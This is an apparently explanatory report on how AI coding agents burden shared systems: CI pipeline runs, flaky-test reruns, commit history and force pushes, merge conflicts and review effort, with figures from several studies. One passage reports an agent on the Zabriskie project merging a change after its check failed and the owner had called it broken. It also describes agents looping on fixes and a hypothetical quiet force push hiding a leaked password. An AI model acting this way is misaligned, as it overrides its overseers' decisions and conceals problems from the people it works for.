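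Pipeline runs use fairly little electricity. If a two-core runner draws 20 watts including cooling, which is probably a high estimate, a ten-minute run uses about 3.3 watt-hours, as much as a 10-watt light bulb uses in 20 minutes. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, this costs about a twentieth of a cent, while GitHub charges six cents for the run. If every machine behind the 2.1 billion minutes in April drew 20 watts, GitHub Actions would need about four megawatts on average. This leaves out the electricity used by the agent's own model and the energy needed to make the machines. Even if the estimate is several times too low, a team with a busy queue loses far more to waiting than to electricity.

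### Separating useful runs from wasted ones

A pipeline run is wasted if its result could not change what anyone does next, either because nobody needs it or because someone already has it. A run that passes on a commit the agent has already replaced is usually wasted, but a failed run that reveals a bug is useful. Waste is hard to measure because CI records show whether a run passed but not whether anyone needed the result.

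The number of runs per merged PR gives a rough check on whether agents are mostly adding pointless runs, because it should climb if they are. On GitHub, it barely changed in the year to September 2026, as Actions runs rose fourfold and merged PRs rose nearly fourfold. Pushes and commits grew about fivefold, so each merged PR came with roughly a quarter more of both.

The comparison covers all of GitHub, so it could hide heavy waste in some repositories, and it counts a ten-second run the same as a two-hour one. A merge also doesn't prove that the change was worth making. EconoTimes points out that GitHub's figures measure activity, not the quality of the resulting software.

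Shah and colleagues provide more direct evidence about agents. They found success rates from 65% for Claude to 94% for Codex, but those two agents had very few runs. Claude had only 37, so the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 49% to 78%, which includes the rates for Cursor (72%) and Devin (77%). Devin accounted for more than 70% of all runs, so any overall average mostly describes an early version of Devin.

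Shah and colleagues also found that repositories with more agent PRs tended to have lower success rates, with a correlation of −0.34 (Spearman's measure, which compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1). They call this weak and suggest that agent activity "may" degrade CI performance. They don't compare agents with people in the same repositories, so the correlation doesn't establish that agents clog the pipeline by repeatedly failing and pushing again. Large projects may have both more agent PRs and stricter checks, which could explain the correlation.

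Part of the correlation could also come from arithmetic. Suppose every run in every project has an 80% chance of passing. A project with a single run has an 80% chance of a perfect record, while one with a hundred runs will almost certainly have some failures. If researchers ranked these projects by success rate, the ones with more runs would tend to rank lower, even though the agents performed equally well everywhere.

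The number of failed runs per PR is a closer measure of retry storms. Shah and colleagues counted 9,012 failed runs across 2,519 PRs with failures, about 3.6 per PR. The paper doesn't separate agents that may have failed several times in a row from those that may have made one mistake that broke three or four workflows at once. It also leaves out 9,404 agent-triggered runs that ended in neither success nor failure. These would include cancelled runs, some of which had already used machine time.

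Meiklejohn examined the pipeline runs from a single night on one project, Zabriskie, when about a dozen PRs were in progress and OpenAI's Codex was doing most of the work. GitHub's history shows 168 runs totaling 195 hours of runner time; 49 of the runs failed and 10 were cancelled. A failed run used about 70 minutes of machine time on average, almost exactly as much as a successful one.

The estimate of how much was wasted that night depends on which runs are counted. Meiklejohn had used about $180 of a $200 CI quota, and allocates $60 of it to the failed and cancelled runs. But many of the successful runs were needed only because an earlier failure had forced another commit, so Meiklejohn regards most of the $180 as the cost of bad test design. Reading logs and attempting repairs also used an estimated two million agent tokens. Meiklejohn owned the project and paid the bills, so hardly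 any of this cost fell on others. On a shared team, the same 195 hours of runner time would have delayed colleagues who had nothing to do with those PRs.

### Flaky tests and reruns

When a run fails, the easiest response for the person or agent who started it is often to run it again. If a flaky test caused the failure, the second run may pass. Rare failures add up in a large test suite. If each of 200 tests fails at random once in every 1,000 runs, the chance that at least one fails in a given run is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. A team that reruns the whole suite until it passes will need an average of 1.22 runs for each change.

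The extra 22% matters more when the machines are already busy. On a single runner with ten-minute jobs, it would push utilisation from 70% to about 86% and the average wait for everyone on the team from 23 minutes to 59, even though each test works 99.9% of the time. Rerunning only the failed shard would avoid most of the extra load, if the team's CI system allows it.

Reruns can also hide real bugs. If an agent introduces a timing error that makes a test fail half the time, then runs the test up to three times and stops at the first pass, it has an 87.5% chance of getting a green check for broken code. A pass after a failure shows that the result varies, but not whether the fault lies in the test, the machine or the new code.

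A green check can be wrong on the first attempt too. *On the Illusion of Success* (Aïdasso, Bordeleau and Tizghadam, 2025), a study of industrial CI cited by Shah and colleagues, examined "silent failures", which are jobs marked as successful although they didn't finish all of their work. A developer who suspects one has a good reason to rerun a job that passed, so a rule that treats every such rerun as waste would be too strict.

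Blind reruns are most wasteful when a test fails every time. Most of the Zabriskie failures were of this kind, and their causes were unrelated to the PR under test. The agents that wrote the tests had used the same fictional user in about half of them. When one test gave that user a ticket to a concert, another test failed because it expected exactly one person to attend. Later, someone changed how the database identified duplicate songs without updating the file that supplied the test data, and several open PRs failed at once.

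Reruns could not fix these problems, and repairing each PR separately did little to help. An agent would investigate a failure, patch the visible symptom and start another run, while a second agent began the same investigation on another PR. Meiklejohn argues that a person gives up after a few expensive reruns, whereas an agent can keep going indefinitely. Meiklejohn also kept the loop going by upgrading from a $100 Codex plan to a $200 one during the night so the agents could continue working, and later wrote that preventing the failures had been the owner's job, not the agents'.

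### When agents reduce the load

Agents can also remove the causes of wasted runs. Flaky tests are a good place to start because fixing one benefits every later run. Suppose a project has 1,000 runs a week at 70 machine minutes each, and one flaky test causes 1% of them to fail. Full reruns then take 700 machine minutes a week. To check a repair, an agent could run that test 300 times. If the test still failed 1% of the time, it would have only a 5% chance of passing all 300. For a test that takes one second, the check takes five minutes on the agent's own machine and doesn't use the shared pipeline.

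CircleCI, which sells CI services, has an agent called Chunk that does this kind of repair. In a customer story, Anthropic reports that more than four in five of Chunk's tasks now start automatically when a failure occurs, and that one large customer's analysis time fell from 14 hours to 18 minutes. Both companies have an interest in presenting the product well. The figures cover how tasks start and how long analysis takes, so a team would still need to compare its reruns before and after adopting Chunk to know whether it reduced the load on its runners.

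Two Datadog engineers used Claude Code to build the new service that supplies copies of repositories to CI jobs, and the company measured a reduction in server load as a result. Thompson and Esponda report that traffic to the service grew about 20-fold in four months, while the median response time stayed around 40 milliseconds. The processor time that the old system spent on fetches fell to between a third and a quarter of its earlier level, even though CI activity kept growing. The engineers credit their own discipline more than the model. They revised each design several times before writing code and checked every change against measurements from real use.

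The agents on Zabriskie tried something similar with much less preparation. Each shard was applying the same 900 database changes, so one agent proposed building the database once and giving every shard a copy. Linear had made a comparable change successfully, and Meiklejohn still thinks the idea is probably right. But on Zabriskie, building the shared copy took about 11 minutes, and an entire run had previously taken 13. The agent kept patching the proposal for more than half an hour, and each attempt started more runs. At 2:51 a.m., with some of the repository's protections temporarily relaxed, the agent merged the change even though its check had failed and Meiklejohn had already identified it as broken. Another PR reversed the change a minute later, but the runs the change had started kept going until someone cancelled them by hand.

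## Extra commits and rewritten history

The second PR on Zabriskie put the code back to what it had been a minute earlier, but the project's history now contains both the mistake and its reversal. Developers normally undo a change in Git this way, by adding another commit. A coding agent that adds too many commits makes the history harder to search and gives the host more work, though this burden is usually small and spread over many people. An agent that replaces commits with a force push may leave a neater history, but any colleagues who have built on the old commits then have to repair their branches.

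### What teammates use history for

When a developer finds a puzzling line in the calendar program, she can run `git blame` to see the last commit that changed each line, with its author and date. If the commit's message is "Accept 29 February in leap years", she knows why the line is there, but if it is "checkpoint 14", she has to read the commits around it or track down the PR.

Developers also undo work one commit at a time with `git revert`. As Lin, Zhou and Li point out in *AtomicCommitBench* (2026), a version bump is harder to revert safely if the same commit also changes how the program behaves.

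Coding agents also read commit history. Willison suggests starting a new session by telling the agent to look at recent changes, which loads context from the commit log. A badly organised history could mislead the agent. For example, a developer adding a feature might commit a new class and its test but forget a line of configuration, then add it later in an unrelated commit. An agent looking for an example to copy may find only the incomplete version and repeat the bug. Lin and colleagues describe this risk but didn't test how often it happens.

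Careless commits interfere most with `git bisect`, which finds the commit that introduced a bug. The developer names an old commit where the program worked and a recent one where it doesn't. Git checks out the commit halfway between them for her to test, discards the half that can't contain the first bad commit, and repeats. In an example in Git's manual, a search with 337 commits left needs about nine more tests. Five times as many commits would add just two or three tests, so a long history slows the search only slightly if every commit in it works.

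Broken commits are another matter. Suppose an agent completes four tasks, A to D, and each leaves four commits on the main branch: three checkpoints that don't build and a final one that does. Task C, which covers commits 9 to 12, introduced a bug. The search goes like this:

1. Git picks commit 8, the end of task B. It works, so the bug came later.
2. Git picks commit 12, the end of task C. It has the bug, so the first bad commit is somewhere from 9 to 12.
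3. Git picks commit 10, which doesn't build, so the developer skips it.
4. Git offers the other two checkpoints, 9 and 11. They don't build either.

Git can now report only that the first bad commit is one of four. The developer has made five attempts, three of them useless, to identify task C as the source, which would have taken two tests if each task had one working commit.

Developers often let a script run the tests, and broken checkpoints can then lead the search to the wrong commit. Git reserves exit code 125 for commits that a script can't test. If the script instead returns an ordinary failure code for a broken checkpoint from before the bug, Git discards all the later commits, including the one that introduced the bug, and identifies an unrelated commit as the cause.

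A team can avoid most of this by merging each PR into the main branch with a merge commit. A developer who knows about `git bisect`'s `--first-parent` option can then restrict the search to the main line, so she tests whole PRs and skips the checkpoints inside them.

### How large and how well labelled agents' commits are

Agent PRs in the AIDev data average only a few commits each, so the data don't show agents flooding projects with tiny commits. The popular subset that Li and colleagues compiled has about 2.6 commits per PR. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found almost the same rate, with 1,171 commits in 438 refactoring PRs. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found a higher rate for security work, with 2,823 commits in 675 PRs, or about 4.2 each. These averages could hide a few PRs with dozens of checkpoint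 commits.

Agents' commits may instead be too large. *Agentic Much?* (2026) found that commits with signs of a coding agent added more lines, deleted more lines and touched more files than human commits. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, cites a finding by Robbes and colleagues that the median AI commit is three times as large, but in its own data AI-generated commits deleted fewer lines than human ones. Some of the size difference could arise if teams combine a whole PR into one commit more often when merging agents' work.

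The quality of commit messages varies by agent. In the security PRs, 70.4% of messages explained both what had changed and why. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) rated messages with an automatic classifier and found that Codex scored low on every kind of task, while Claude's scores varied the most. Neither study found that good messages reliably helped a PR get accepted, so operators have little immediate reason to ask for better ones, even though poor messages make it harder for a developer who runs `git blame` a year later to understand the change.

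None of these studies counted force pushes. A PR's commit list, retrieved afterward, shows only the commits that survived, so a branch that an agent rewrote ten times can look the same as one it never rewrote. GitHub records each force push in the PR's timeline, so researchers could count them, but these data don't show whether agents rewrite history more often than people do.

### What a push costs the host

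GitHub's engineers blame agents for some of the load on its servers. "An agent in a tight loop commits or checkpoints after nearly every action," wrote the GitHub engineer Brian Celenza, whom Smith quotes. But if an agent makes fifty local commits and pushes once, GitHub has only one push to process. Across GitHub, there are about two commits per push, much as there were a year earlier, so the growth in commits hasn't come from agents putting more of them into each push.

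Martí explains in *Git at any scale* that a push consists of a package of new commits and files and an instruction to move a reference, the pointer that records which commit a branch ends on. Nobody can see the new commits until the pointer moves, so the host can copy the package to its servers in any order, as long as the servers agree on the pointer.

GitHub's older storage system, Spokes, keeps five full copies of most repositories, and every copy takes part in every write. According to Martí, the servers agree in three rounds of messages, each as slow as the slowest server. *GitHub's Stretching Spokes* (2017) adds that the system computes a checksum for every copy after each update, to confirm that they still match. The extra copies help when many people read the repository, but each one can make pushes slower.

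Spokes also locks the whole repository during a write (ServerNews, *GitHub перевела 99,99999 % репозиториев в облако Azure*, 2026), so an agent's push to one branch can delay a colleague's push to another. The delay matters more now that GitHub is moving repository copies to Microsoft's Azure cloud, about 1,600 kilometres from its own data centres, because a round trip over that distance takes about 25 milliseconds. If a write holds the lock for three round trips, or 75 milliseconds, the repository can accept at most 13 pushes a second, and a colleague who pushes behind a hundred queued agent pushes would wait seven or eight seconds. That is a nuisance in GitHub's busiest repositories and irrelevant in most others, where the pipeline run that follows a push is a much greater burden on teammates.

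GitHub is removing this bottleneck in two stages. *The bridge to agent-scale Git infrastructure* (White and Dye, 2026) describes the first, in which servers agree on each reference separately, so pushes to different branches can proceed at the same time. ServerNews reports that this raised throughput three- to fourfold in internal tests.

The second stage is a new storage design, which Raman and Celenza (2026) describe in *Inside GitHub's new Git storage architecture*. It requires agreement only when a reference moves. File storage, security scans and maintenance run separately, and most of the data is stored in Azure's general-purpose storage. The system handled 5,000 agents and 7,200 pushes a second in internal tests, according to Human Coders News' *GitHub présente Rubicon, sa nouvelle architecture de stockage Git pour les agents* (2026). GitLab, a competing host, proposes a similar separation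 for its own system in *Scaling Git*.

These changes mainly help agents that work on separate branches. Every merge into the main branch still moves the same pointer, so merges must happen in order. Agents also add load by creating many small repositories, many of which they soon abandon. Martí says a system like Spokes needs at least three copies of each, even if nobody opens it again. Martí works for Cursor, which has built a rival system and so has a reason to emphasise Spokes's weaknesses, but GitHub's own engineers describe much the same problem with writes.

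### Should every agent step be a commit?

Some developers want agents to record far more history. Rickard, in *Pushing 4.7M Commits an Hour*, argues that every agent should have a branch and that Git should store a snapshot of every turn, so that people can trace each change to the step that produced it. Rickard is building a Git host for this purpose and reports 4.79 million pushes an hour to a single repository in a benchmark.

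Frequent commits also have a practical benefit. *Checkpoint Commit Patterns* gives the example of an agent that writes 500 lines, of which the last 50 break the build. If the agent committed a checkpoint after line 450, it can return to that version, and nobody has to pick out the bad lines by hand.

Developers who prefer fewer commits can point to the spoiled bisect search and the load on the host. A complete record also preserves things nobody wants, such as a password that an agent wrote into a file and deleted a minute later. The dispute reflects an older disagreement about what commit history is for. Git's online book describes one camp that treats it as a record of what happened, and another that treats it as the story of how the project was made, which an author may edit before publication.

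Recovery and audit are good reasons to keep checkpoints, but they don't require a shared branch. An agent can return to a commit that exists only on its own machine. An audit requires a record that the agent can't alter, and an ordinary branch is a poor choice because an agent with permission to force-push can replace it. *git-agent*, a small experimental tool, keeps every step in a separate "shadow history" and later turns it into clean commits. A tool like this gives the operator the details without making teammates read them, but for an audit the operator would also have to keep a copy where the agent can't change it.

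Agents on temporary cloud machines have a good reason to push checkpoints, because unpushed work is lost if the machine is deleted. These pushes should preferably go to a branch where they don't start the tests. The chip maker Espressif advises developers who use agents to have a commit made after each coherent, verified state. Such commits are frequent enough to limit losses, and they keep broken code out of the history.

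### Whether squashing settles the dispute

Many teams let contributors commit as they like and then squash each PR, combining its commits into a single new one when they merge it. The main branch gets one tested commit per PR, so bisect works again. On GitHub, the original checkpoint commits remain visible on the PR's page.

Squashing commits at the merge doesn't undo the load they have already put on shared systems, because by then the host has processed every push and the runners have tested many of them. Squashing can also cause trouble for a colleague who started work from the agent's branch before the merge. Her branch contains the original commits, while the main branch has one new commit with the same changes, and Git doesn't recognise them as the same work.

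Squashing also adds to the problem when an agent fixes a bug and reorganises a file in the same PR. Both changes end up in one commit, so nobody can later revert the reorganisation without losing the fix. To avoid this, the agent would have to put the changes in separate PRs, or in separate commits that the team doesn't squash.

Lin and colleagues tested whether agents can split a finished change into separate commits. They took 800 series of commits from ten Python projects, combined each series into a single change, and asked agents to split it up again. They compared the results with the developers' own commits on a scale where 1 means identical groups and 0 is the average score for random grouping. GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex tool scored 0.46, GLM-5 scored 0.43, and two other models scored about 0.3. Making one commit per file scored 0.34, slightly better than the two weaker models.

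A low score doesn't necessarily mean a bad history, because developers can reasonably split the same change in different ways. Lin and colleagues therefore also reverted one commit at a time and checked whether each resulting test failure occurred for only one of the commits. In the 151 series where this was possible, 91.7% of failures were limited to one commit with GPT-5.4's split and 92.2% with the developers' own. At least in that sample, an agent could apparently separate its already mixed work well enough for later reverts, and current models are probably better at it.

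Squashing therefore settles most of the dispute when a PR does one thing. The agent can make as many local checkpoints as it needs, push when it has something worth testing, and still leave only one commit on the main branch.

### Why changing one commit changes the later ones

Git identifies each commit by a hash, a long code it computes from the commit's contents. These include the project's files at that point, the author, the dates, the message and the hash of the previous commit, called the parent. UT Austin's course slides on Git explain that a commit has the same hash in every copy of the repository, which lets two developers confirm that they have the same history.

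Suppose a branch has three commits, A, B and C, in that order. If an agent corrects a typo in B's message, Git creates a new commit, B′, with a different hash. C contains the hash of its parent, the old B, so to put C after B′, Git has to create another new commit, C′, with the same changes but B′ as its parent. A stays the same because it contains no reference to later commits. If a hundred commits followed B, correcting the typo would give all of them new hashes.

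Developers can replace commits in several ways. Amending (`git commit --amend`) replaces the latest commit. Rebasing reapplies the changes from a series of commits, one by one, from a different starting point. An interactive rebase also lets the developer edit or drop commits, so the agent would use one to amend B when C is already on top of it. Replacing commits is harmless as long as they have never left the agent's machine.

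### When a teammate has built on the old commits

Now suppose the agent had already pushed A, B and C to the shared repository. A teammate fetched them and added her own commit, D, which she hasn't pushed. The agent amends B and tries to push. Git rejects the push because it would discard commits on the server, so the agent force-pushes. The server now has A, B′ and C′, while the teammate has A, B, C and D. The last commit they share is A.

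If she doesn't notice and pulls as usual, Git merges the two histories, and the result contains both versions of B and C. When she pushes, the commits that the agent replaced return to the server. They can also bring back files the agent meant to remove. If B added a file of test data and B′ left it out, Git keeps the file without a warning, because one side added it after A and the other side didn't.

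To repair the branch properly, she has to do the following:

1. Notice that someone has rewritten the branch. Git marks this as a "forced update" when she fetches, but the note is easy to miss.
2. Save her current position under a second branch name, in case the repair goes wrong.
3. Work out which commits are hers. Here it is only D.
4. Rebase D onto C′ and resolve any conflicts.
5. Test again, because she wrote D for the old code.
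6. Push the result. If she had already shared D on another branch, she has to force-push that branch, and anyone who built on D has the same problem.

Git can help with the third step. According to its online book, Git also computes a checksum from a commit's changes alone, without its parent or message. If the agent only corrected B's message, `git pull --rebase` can detect that the old B and C duplicate the new ones and move only D. If the agent changed B's code, Git may apply the old version on top of the new one, causing a conflict. The teammate can avoid this by telling Git to move only the commits after the old C, if she knows that her own work starts there.

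A force push also makes review harder. After an ordinary push, a reviewer who has read B and C can look at just the new commit. After a force push, both commits are new, and GitHub may mark comments as outdated if the lines under them have changed. GitHub also attaches test results to a particular commit, so C′ starts with none. Even if the agent corrected only a message and the files are unchanged, the repository needs a full pipeline run before the PR shows a green check. An extra commit that fixed B's code would also have started a run, but the teammate could have pulled it without repairing anything.

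### What a lease protects

The damage is worse if the teammate has already pushed D to the same branch. In an example from Atlassian, Bob rebases his copy of a branch that he shares with Alice. Git rejects his push because Alice has added commits in the meantime. Bob assumes that his rebase caused the rejection, so he forces the push and overwrites her work. An agent could easily make the same mistake after rewriting a branch, because Git would reject the push anyway, and a rejection caused by a teammate's commits looks much the same.

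Git has a safer option, `--force-with-lease`, which forces the push only if the server's branch still ends on the commit that the local repository recorded when it last checked. In Bob's case, Git would have rejected the push, because the branch had changed since he last fetched it.

The check can fail because fetching updates the local record of the remote branch, even if nobody looks at the new commits. McCutchen (2017), in *Tools that do an automatic fetch defeat "git push --force-with-lease"*, reported that the editor Visual Studio Code fetched every three minutes by default. After such a fetch, Bob's local record would include Alice's commits even if he hadn't seen them, and his push would go through.

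An agent can cause this problem without an editor if it fetches new commits and then force-pushes without accounting for them, because the fetch disables the lease's protection. Operators also sometimes give several agents separate working folders on a single clone. Those folders share one record of the server's branches, so one agent's fetch can weaken another's lease.

A second option, `--force-if-includes`, deals with the background fetch by also requiring that the developer has checked out the branch's latest commit, as would happen in a normal pull (adamj.eu, *Git*, 2023). The agent can instead name the exact commit it expects to replace, and then a fetch makes no difference.

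Even a lease that works correctly protects only commits on the server. In the earlier example, the teammate had commit D on her laptop, and the server's branch hadn't moved since the agent's last push. The lease would therefore have allowed the force push, and she would still have had to repair her branch.

### What Git can recover

Git rarely deletes an old commit immediately. Each clone keeps a local log, the reflog, of the commits that its branches have pointed to. If an agent replaces commit B with B′ and later needs B, it can find B in the reflog and restore it. By default, Git keeps these entries for 90 days, or 30 days if the branch no longer contains the commit.

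The log covers only commits that have been in that clone, so it can't help recover commits that the agent overwrote without fetching. As Reno notes, the colleague may be able to restore them if she still has them locally. GitHub usually keeps overwritten commits for some time, so someone who knows the old hash, perhaps from a pipeline log, can often recover them. If the agent runs on a temporary cloud machine, its local log disappears with the machine.

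Uncommitted work is much easier to lose. Git stores a file's contents when someone commits the file or marks it for the next commit with `git add`. Before that, an edit exists only in the working folder. An agent can erase it by running `git reset --hard`, which returns tracked files to their last committed state, or `git clean`, which deletes files that Git doesn't track. Git then has no copy to restore. A file that was added but not committed may still be in Git's storage without its name, and finding it can take a while. Otherwise, the developer can recover the work only if her editor or a backup kept a copy.

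A local checkpoint is most useful just before a command that could destroy something, particularly if the agent shares a folder with a person. It creates no extra work for the team unless the agent pushes it.

### "Never rewrite shared history"

Developers often shorten the advice about force pushes to "never rewrite shared history". The book *Pro Git* warns more precisely against rebasing commits that exist outside your repository and that people may have based work on. The short version is easier for an agent to follow, but it doesn't fit some cases well.

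Rewriting history doesn't secure a leaked password. Suppose an agent commits a configuration file containing the database password and pushes it. If the agent then removes the file from the history and force-pushes, the history looks clean, but the password still works. Anyone who fetched in the meantime has a copy, and people run automatic scanners that look for passwords and keys in public repositories. On GitHub, the old commit may also remain available in forks, which are other users' copies of the repository, or to anyone who has its hash.

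The owner of a leaked password should change it first. Once the old password is useless, removing it from the history adds very little security, and usually not enough to justify the repair work it creates for teammates. The agent should report the leak immediately, even if that embarrasses its operator, because a quiet force push could delay the password change, which is the only step that helps.

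Some leaks can't be fixed this way, because nobody can change a customer's medical history after an agent commits it by mistake. Rewriting the shared history is worthwhile in these cases, but a force push alone isn't enough. The owner also has to tell everyone to replace their clones, since a teammate who merges an old branch can bring the file back, and ask the host to delete its remaining copies. This requires the whole team to coordinate, so the owner, not the agent, should decide whether to do it.

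If the agent notices the password before it pushes, none of this applies. It can amend the commit and carry on.

Other projects require contributors to rewrite their branches by rebasing onto the latest main branch before merging, so that the history forms a single line. Contributors there have agreed to this and know that a PR's branch may change, so an agent that refuses to force-push is failing to follow the project's rules. The agreement covers only the PR's own branch, not main.

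An agent would do better to rebase a pull request when a conflict appears or a reviewer is ready to merge than to rebase on a schedule. Watanabe and colleagues suggest that agents could periodically rebase their branches onto the main one, which would save developers some routine maintenance. But each rebase replaces the commits under review and usually starts the tests again. If an agent rebased twenty open pull requests every day and each test run took ten minutes of machine time, the tests would use 200 minutes a day, even if nobody looked at the pull requests.

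The hardest case is when an agent pushes to a branch that only it uses, and a colleague fetches the branch to try the fix and starts building on it without telling anyone. Git's book allows rewriting here if nobody has based work on the commits, but the agent can't establish that. It can check whether other branches on the server contain the same commits, or whether an open PR depends on them, but it can't see work that exists only on the colleague's laptop.

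The agent can still compare the time a force push is likely to waste with the time it is likely to save. If there is a one in fifty chance that a colleague has built on the branch, and the repair would take her half an hour, a force push wastes an average of 36 seconds of her time. If the team squashes PRs, the agent should add the correction as a new commit, because it will disappear into the final commit and a neater branch is worth almost nothing. If the team keeps individual commits, a clean series may save future readers more than 36 seconds, and the agent can reduce the risk further by announcing the rewrite on the PR and giving the colleague time to object.

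## Merge conflicts and the time of reviewers

An agent can take up a colleague's time even if it never touches a branch she is using. When both change the same part of a program, someone has to reconcile the two changes, and someone may then have to review the result.

### Three kinds of conflict

Xu and colleagues distinguish textual, build and semantic conflicts. Git can detect only the textual kind. Suppose an agent edits the line in the calendar program that rejects 29 February, while a colleague edits the same line to allow for time zones. Git can combine edits to different parts of a file, but it cannot choose between two versions of one line, so it stops the merge and marks both versions in the file. It also stops if one PR edits a file that the other deletes, or if both create the same file with different contents.

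A build conflict appears only when someone tries to build the merged program. Suppose the colleague changes the date function to require a time zone and updates every existing call, while the agent's PR adds a new call without a time zone. The two PRs touch different lines, so Git merges them without a warning, but the program no longer compiles.

In a semantic conflict, the merged program builds but does the wrong thing. For example, a colleague might change a date function to return times in UTC, the international standard time, while the agent adds a reminder feature that treats those times as local. Each change works alone, but together they send reminders at the wrong hour.

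When two PRs have a textual conflict, the second PR's author usually has to resolve it, because the first is already in the main branch. An agent may finish a small change within the hour, while a colleague spends three days on a larger one, so she will often merge second even if she started first. A build conflict can affect anyone who next builds the main branch, including people who wrote neither change. A merge queue should catch it earlier, unless the queue itself has a fault, as GitHub's did in April 2026. The queue also catches a semantic conflict if a test happens to cover it. Otherwise, whoever investigates the first complaint about the resulting bug has to deal with it, perhaps months later.

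### How often agent PRs conflict

*AGENTICFLICT* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) reports the largest count of textual conflicts. It simulated merges for 107,026 of the 142,652 unmerged PRs in the AIDev dataset, all those whose commits could still be retrieved. Git reported a conflict in 27.67% of them. The median conflicting PR had conflicts in two files, but a few PRs with very large conflicts raised the average to 4.4 files and about 540 lines.

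Larger PRs conflicted more often, up to a point. The rate was about 10% for PRs that added or deleted around two lines and nearly 30% for those of around 25 lines. It levelled off at 32–33% between 46 and 185 lines and fell slightly for the largest changes. An agent won't necessarily cause fewer conflicts by splitting a change into smaller PRs. At these rates, a dozen two-line PRs would produce an average of 1.2 conflicts, compared with 0.3 for a single 25-line PR, though a conflict in a two-line PR should be easier to resolve.

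The 27.67% conflict rate covers only unmerged PRs, so it doesn't apply to agent PRs as a whole. Developers had to resolve any conflicts in the merged PRs before merging them, and some PRs in the sample may be unmerged because they conflict. Ogenrwot and Businge also tested open PRs against the current version of the project, at least five months after the agents opened them, and a PR that has waited that long is likely to conflict no matter who wrote it. The PRs they found to conflict make up about 3% of all agent PRs in AIDev. The share that conflicted at some point must be higher, but nobody knows by how much.

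Merge conflicts seem to cause few rejections of agent PRs. Ogenrwot and Businge cite a finding by Watanabe and colleagues that conflicts accounted for only about 1.1% of rejections. Developers had probably given up on many of the conflicting PRs for other reasons, so no one needed to resolve those conflicts.

The rate also varied by agent, from about 15% for Copilot to 32% for Codex. Codex wrote 69% of the PRs in the sample, so the overall rate mostly reflects how people used Codex in 2025.

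### Conflicts between agents on the same project

Xu and colleagues found that most agent PRs overlap in time with another one in the same repository, and they tested how often such PRs conflict. They picked one overlapping pair from each of 747 repositories and tried to merge the two PRs with Git, which they were able to test for 716 pairs. The PRs conflicted in 19.8% of pairs written by the same brand of agent (95% interval, 17% to 23%) and 41.7% of pairs written by different brands (33% to 51%). For 27% of the conflicted files, one PR had edited the file and the other had deleted it, and for 15%, both PRs had created the file.

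Xu and colleagues take these results as a sign that agents work without information about each other. That is plausible, but an operator may also have given two agents the same task to see which did better. Two fixes for one bug will often touch the same lines, but the team needs only one of them, so nobody has to resolve the conflict. The rejected PR may still have used runner time and a reviewer's attention. The merge results don't show whether the duplicate work was deliberate.

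Conflicts can multiply quickly when an operator runs many agents at once, because the number of pairs of PRs grows roughly with the square of the number of PRs. If 19.8% of pairs conflict, the operator should expect about two conflicting pairs among five open PRs (ten pairs) and 38 among twenty (190 pairs). She can reduce conflicts by giving the agents tasks in separate parts of the code.

Neither study ran the same test on PRs written by people, so neither shows that agents cause more conflicts than people do. Ogenrwot and Businge cite research on 2,731 Java projects in which nearly 20% of merges needed manual work. That is close to the figure for same-agent pairs, but the Java research counted merges that developers carried out, while Xu and colleagues counted pairs of PRs that may never have merged.

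Simulating merges for human PRs of similar size and age from the same repositories would give a useful baseline. If human PRs conflicted as often as agent PRs, the likely cause would be busy repositories, and agents would add to the problem only by opening more PRs. If human PRs conflicted less often, a more likely cause would be agents' habits, such as starting work without checking what is already under way, and better agents could fix that. Ogenrwot and Businge plan to make this comparison.

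### Why reviewing is still expensive

An agent can write several hundred lines of code in a few minutes, but a reviewer still has to work out what the change is for, whether it does that, and what else it might break. A team can rent another runner almost immediately, but a new reviewer has to learn the project first.

Agents have also made it harder to judge a change by how it looks. A contributor who spent a day on a change had usually thought about the problem and could answer questions about it. Now an agent can produce tidy code, a fluent description and passing tests without any person understanding them. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the work left to reviewers when a PR doesn't make clear its purpose, how it was checked or who will maintain it.

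In a companion paper on what that work involves, *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked reviewers what evidence was enough to approve a change. For AI-written changes, 55.2% chose reasoning through the critical cases themselves, compared with 28.5% for human-written ones. If they still had doubts at the end, 43.9% would block an AI-written change and 19.4% a human-written one. They also chose to rewrite part of the logic themselves as a check more often for AI-written changes. Both papers report 239 respondents from 31 countries, so they probably draw on one survey and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

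Experiments on labelling code as AI-written have had mixed results. In one by Singh and colleagues, described in the companion paper, 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision labelled as human or AI work. The label made no clear difference, but developers were more likely to accept incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Reviewers may therefore be less suspicious of AI in practice than they say they are, and errors in a long, complicated change may get past them whether a person or an AI wrote it.

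### How much attention agent PRs receive

Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, examined 33,707 agent PRs from AIDev and found that 28.3% merged within a minute. They conclude that agents do well on narrow tasks and often fail when a reviewer asks for revisions. But nearly all of the merges within a minute came from Codex, which had 42.9% of its PRs merged that quickly, while no other agent in their breakdown reached 3%. The difference may come from how people use Codex; for example, they may inspect its work before opening a PR. Whatever the reason, a merge within a minute leaves almost no time for anyone else to review the change.

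Dao and colleagues also counted how often agents abandoned a PR after a person commented on it, which they call "ghosting". A PR counted as ghosted if someone had rejected it and the agent made no commits for more than 14 days after the feedback. About 90 of the 2,364 PRs with human feedback (3.8%) met this definition, which hardly supports the paper's description of ghosting as frequent. The true number could be higher, because the count leaves out PRs that sit open without a formal rejection. When an agent abandons a PR, the time the reviewer spent commenting is wasted because her comments don't lead to any improvement.

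The same paper presents a model that predicts which PRs will take the most effort to review, using only information available when an agent opens the PR, such as its size and the types of files it changes. A PR counted as high-effort if it was in the top fifth by number of reviews and comments. When trained on earlier PRs and tested on later ones, the model ranked a high-effort PR above a lower-effort one 96% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Flagging the 20% of PRs that the model ranked highest would catch 69% of the high-effort ones.

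The size of the PR accounts for most of that result. A model that used only the number of changed lines scored 0.93. In repositories that the models had not seen, the full model fell to 0.83 and the size-only model to 0.65, so the other information matters more there. A program that read only the PR's description scored 0.52, barely better than chance. The full model also predicts comments rather than reviewing time, so it misses the time a reviewer spends carefully reading 800 lines and approving them without comment.

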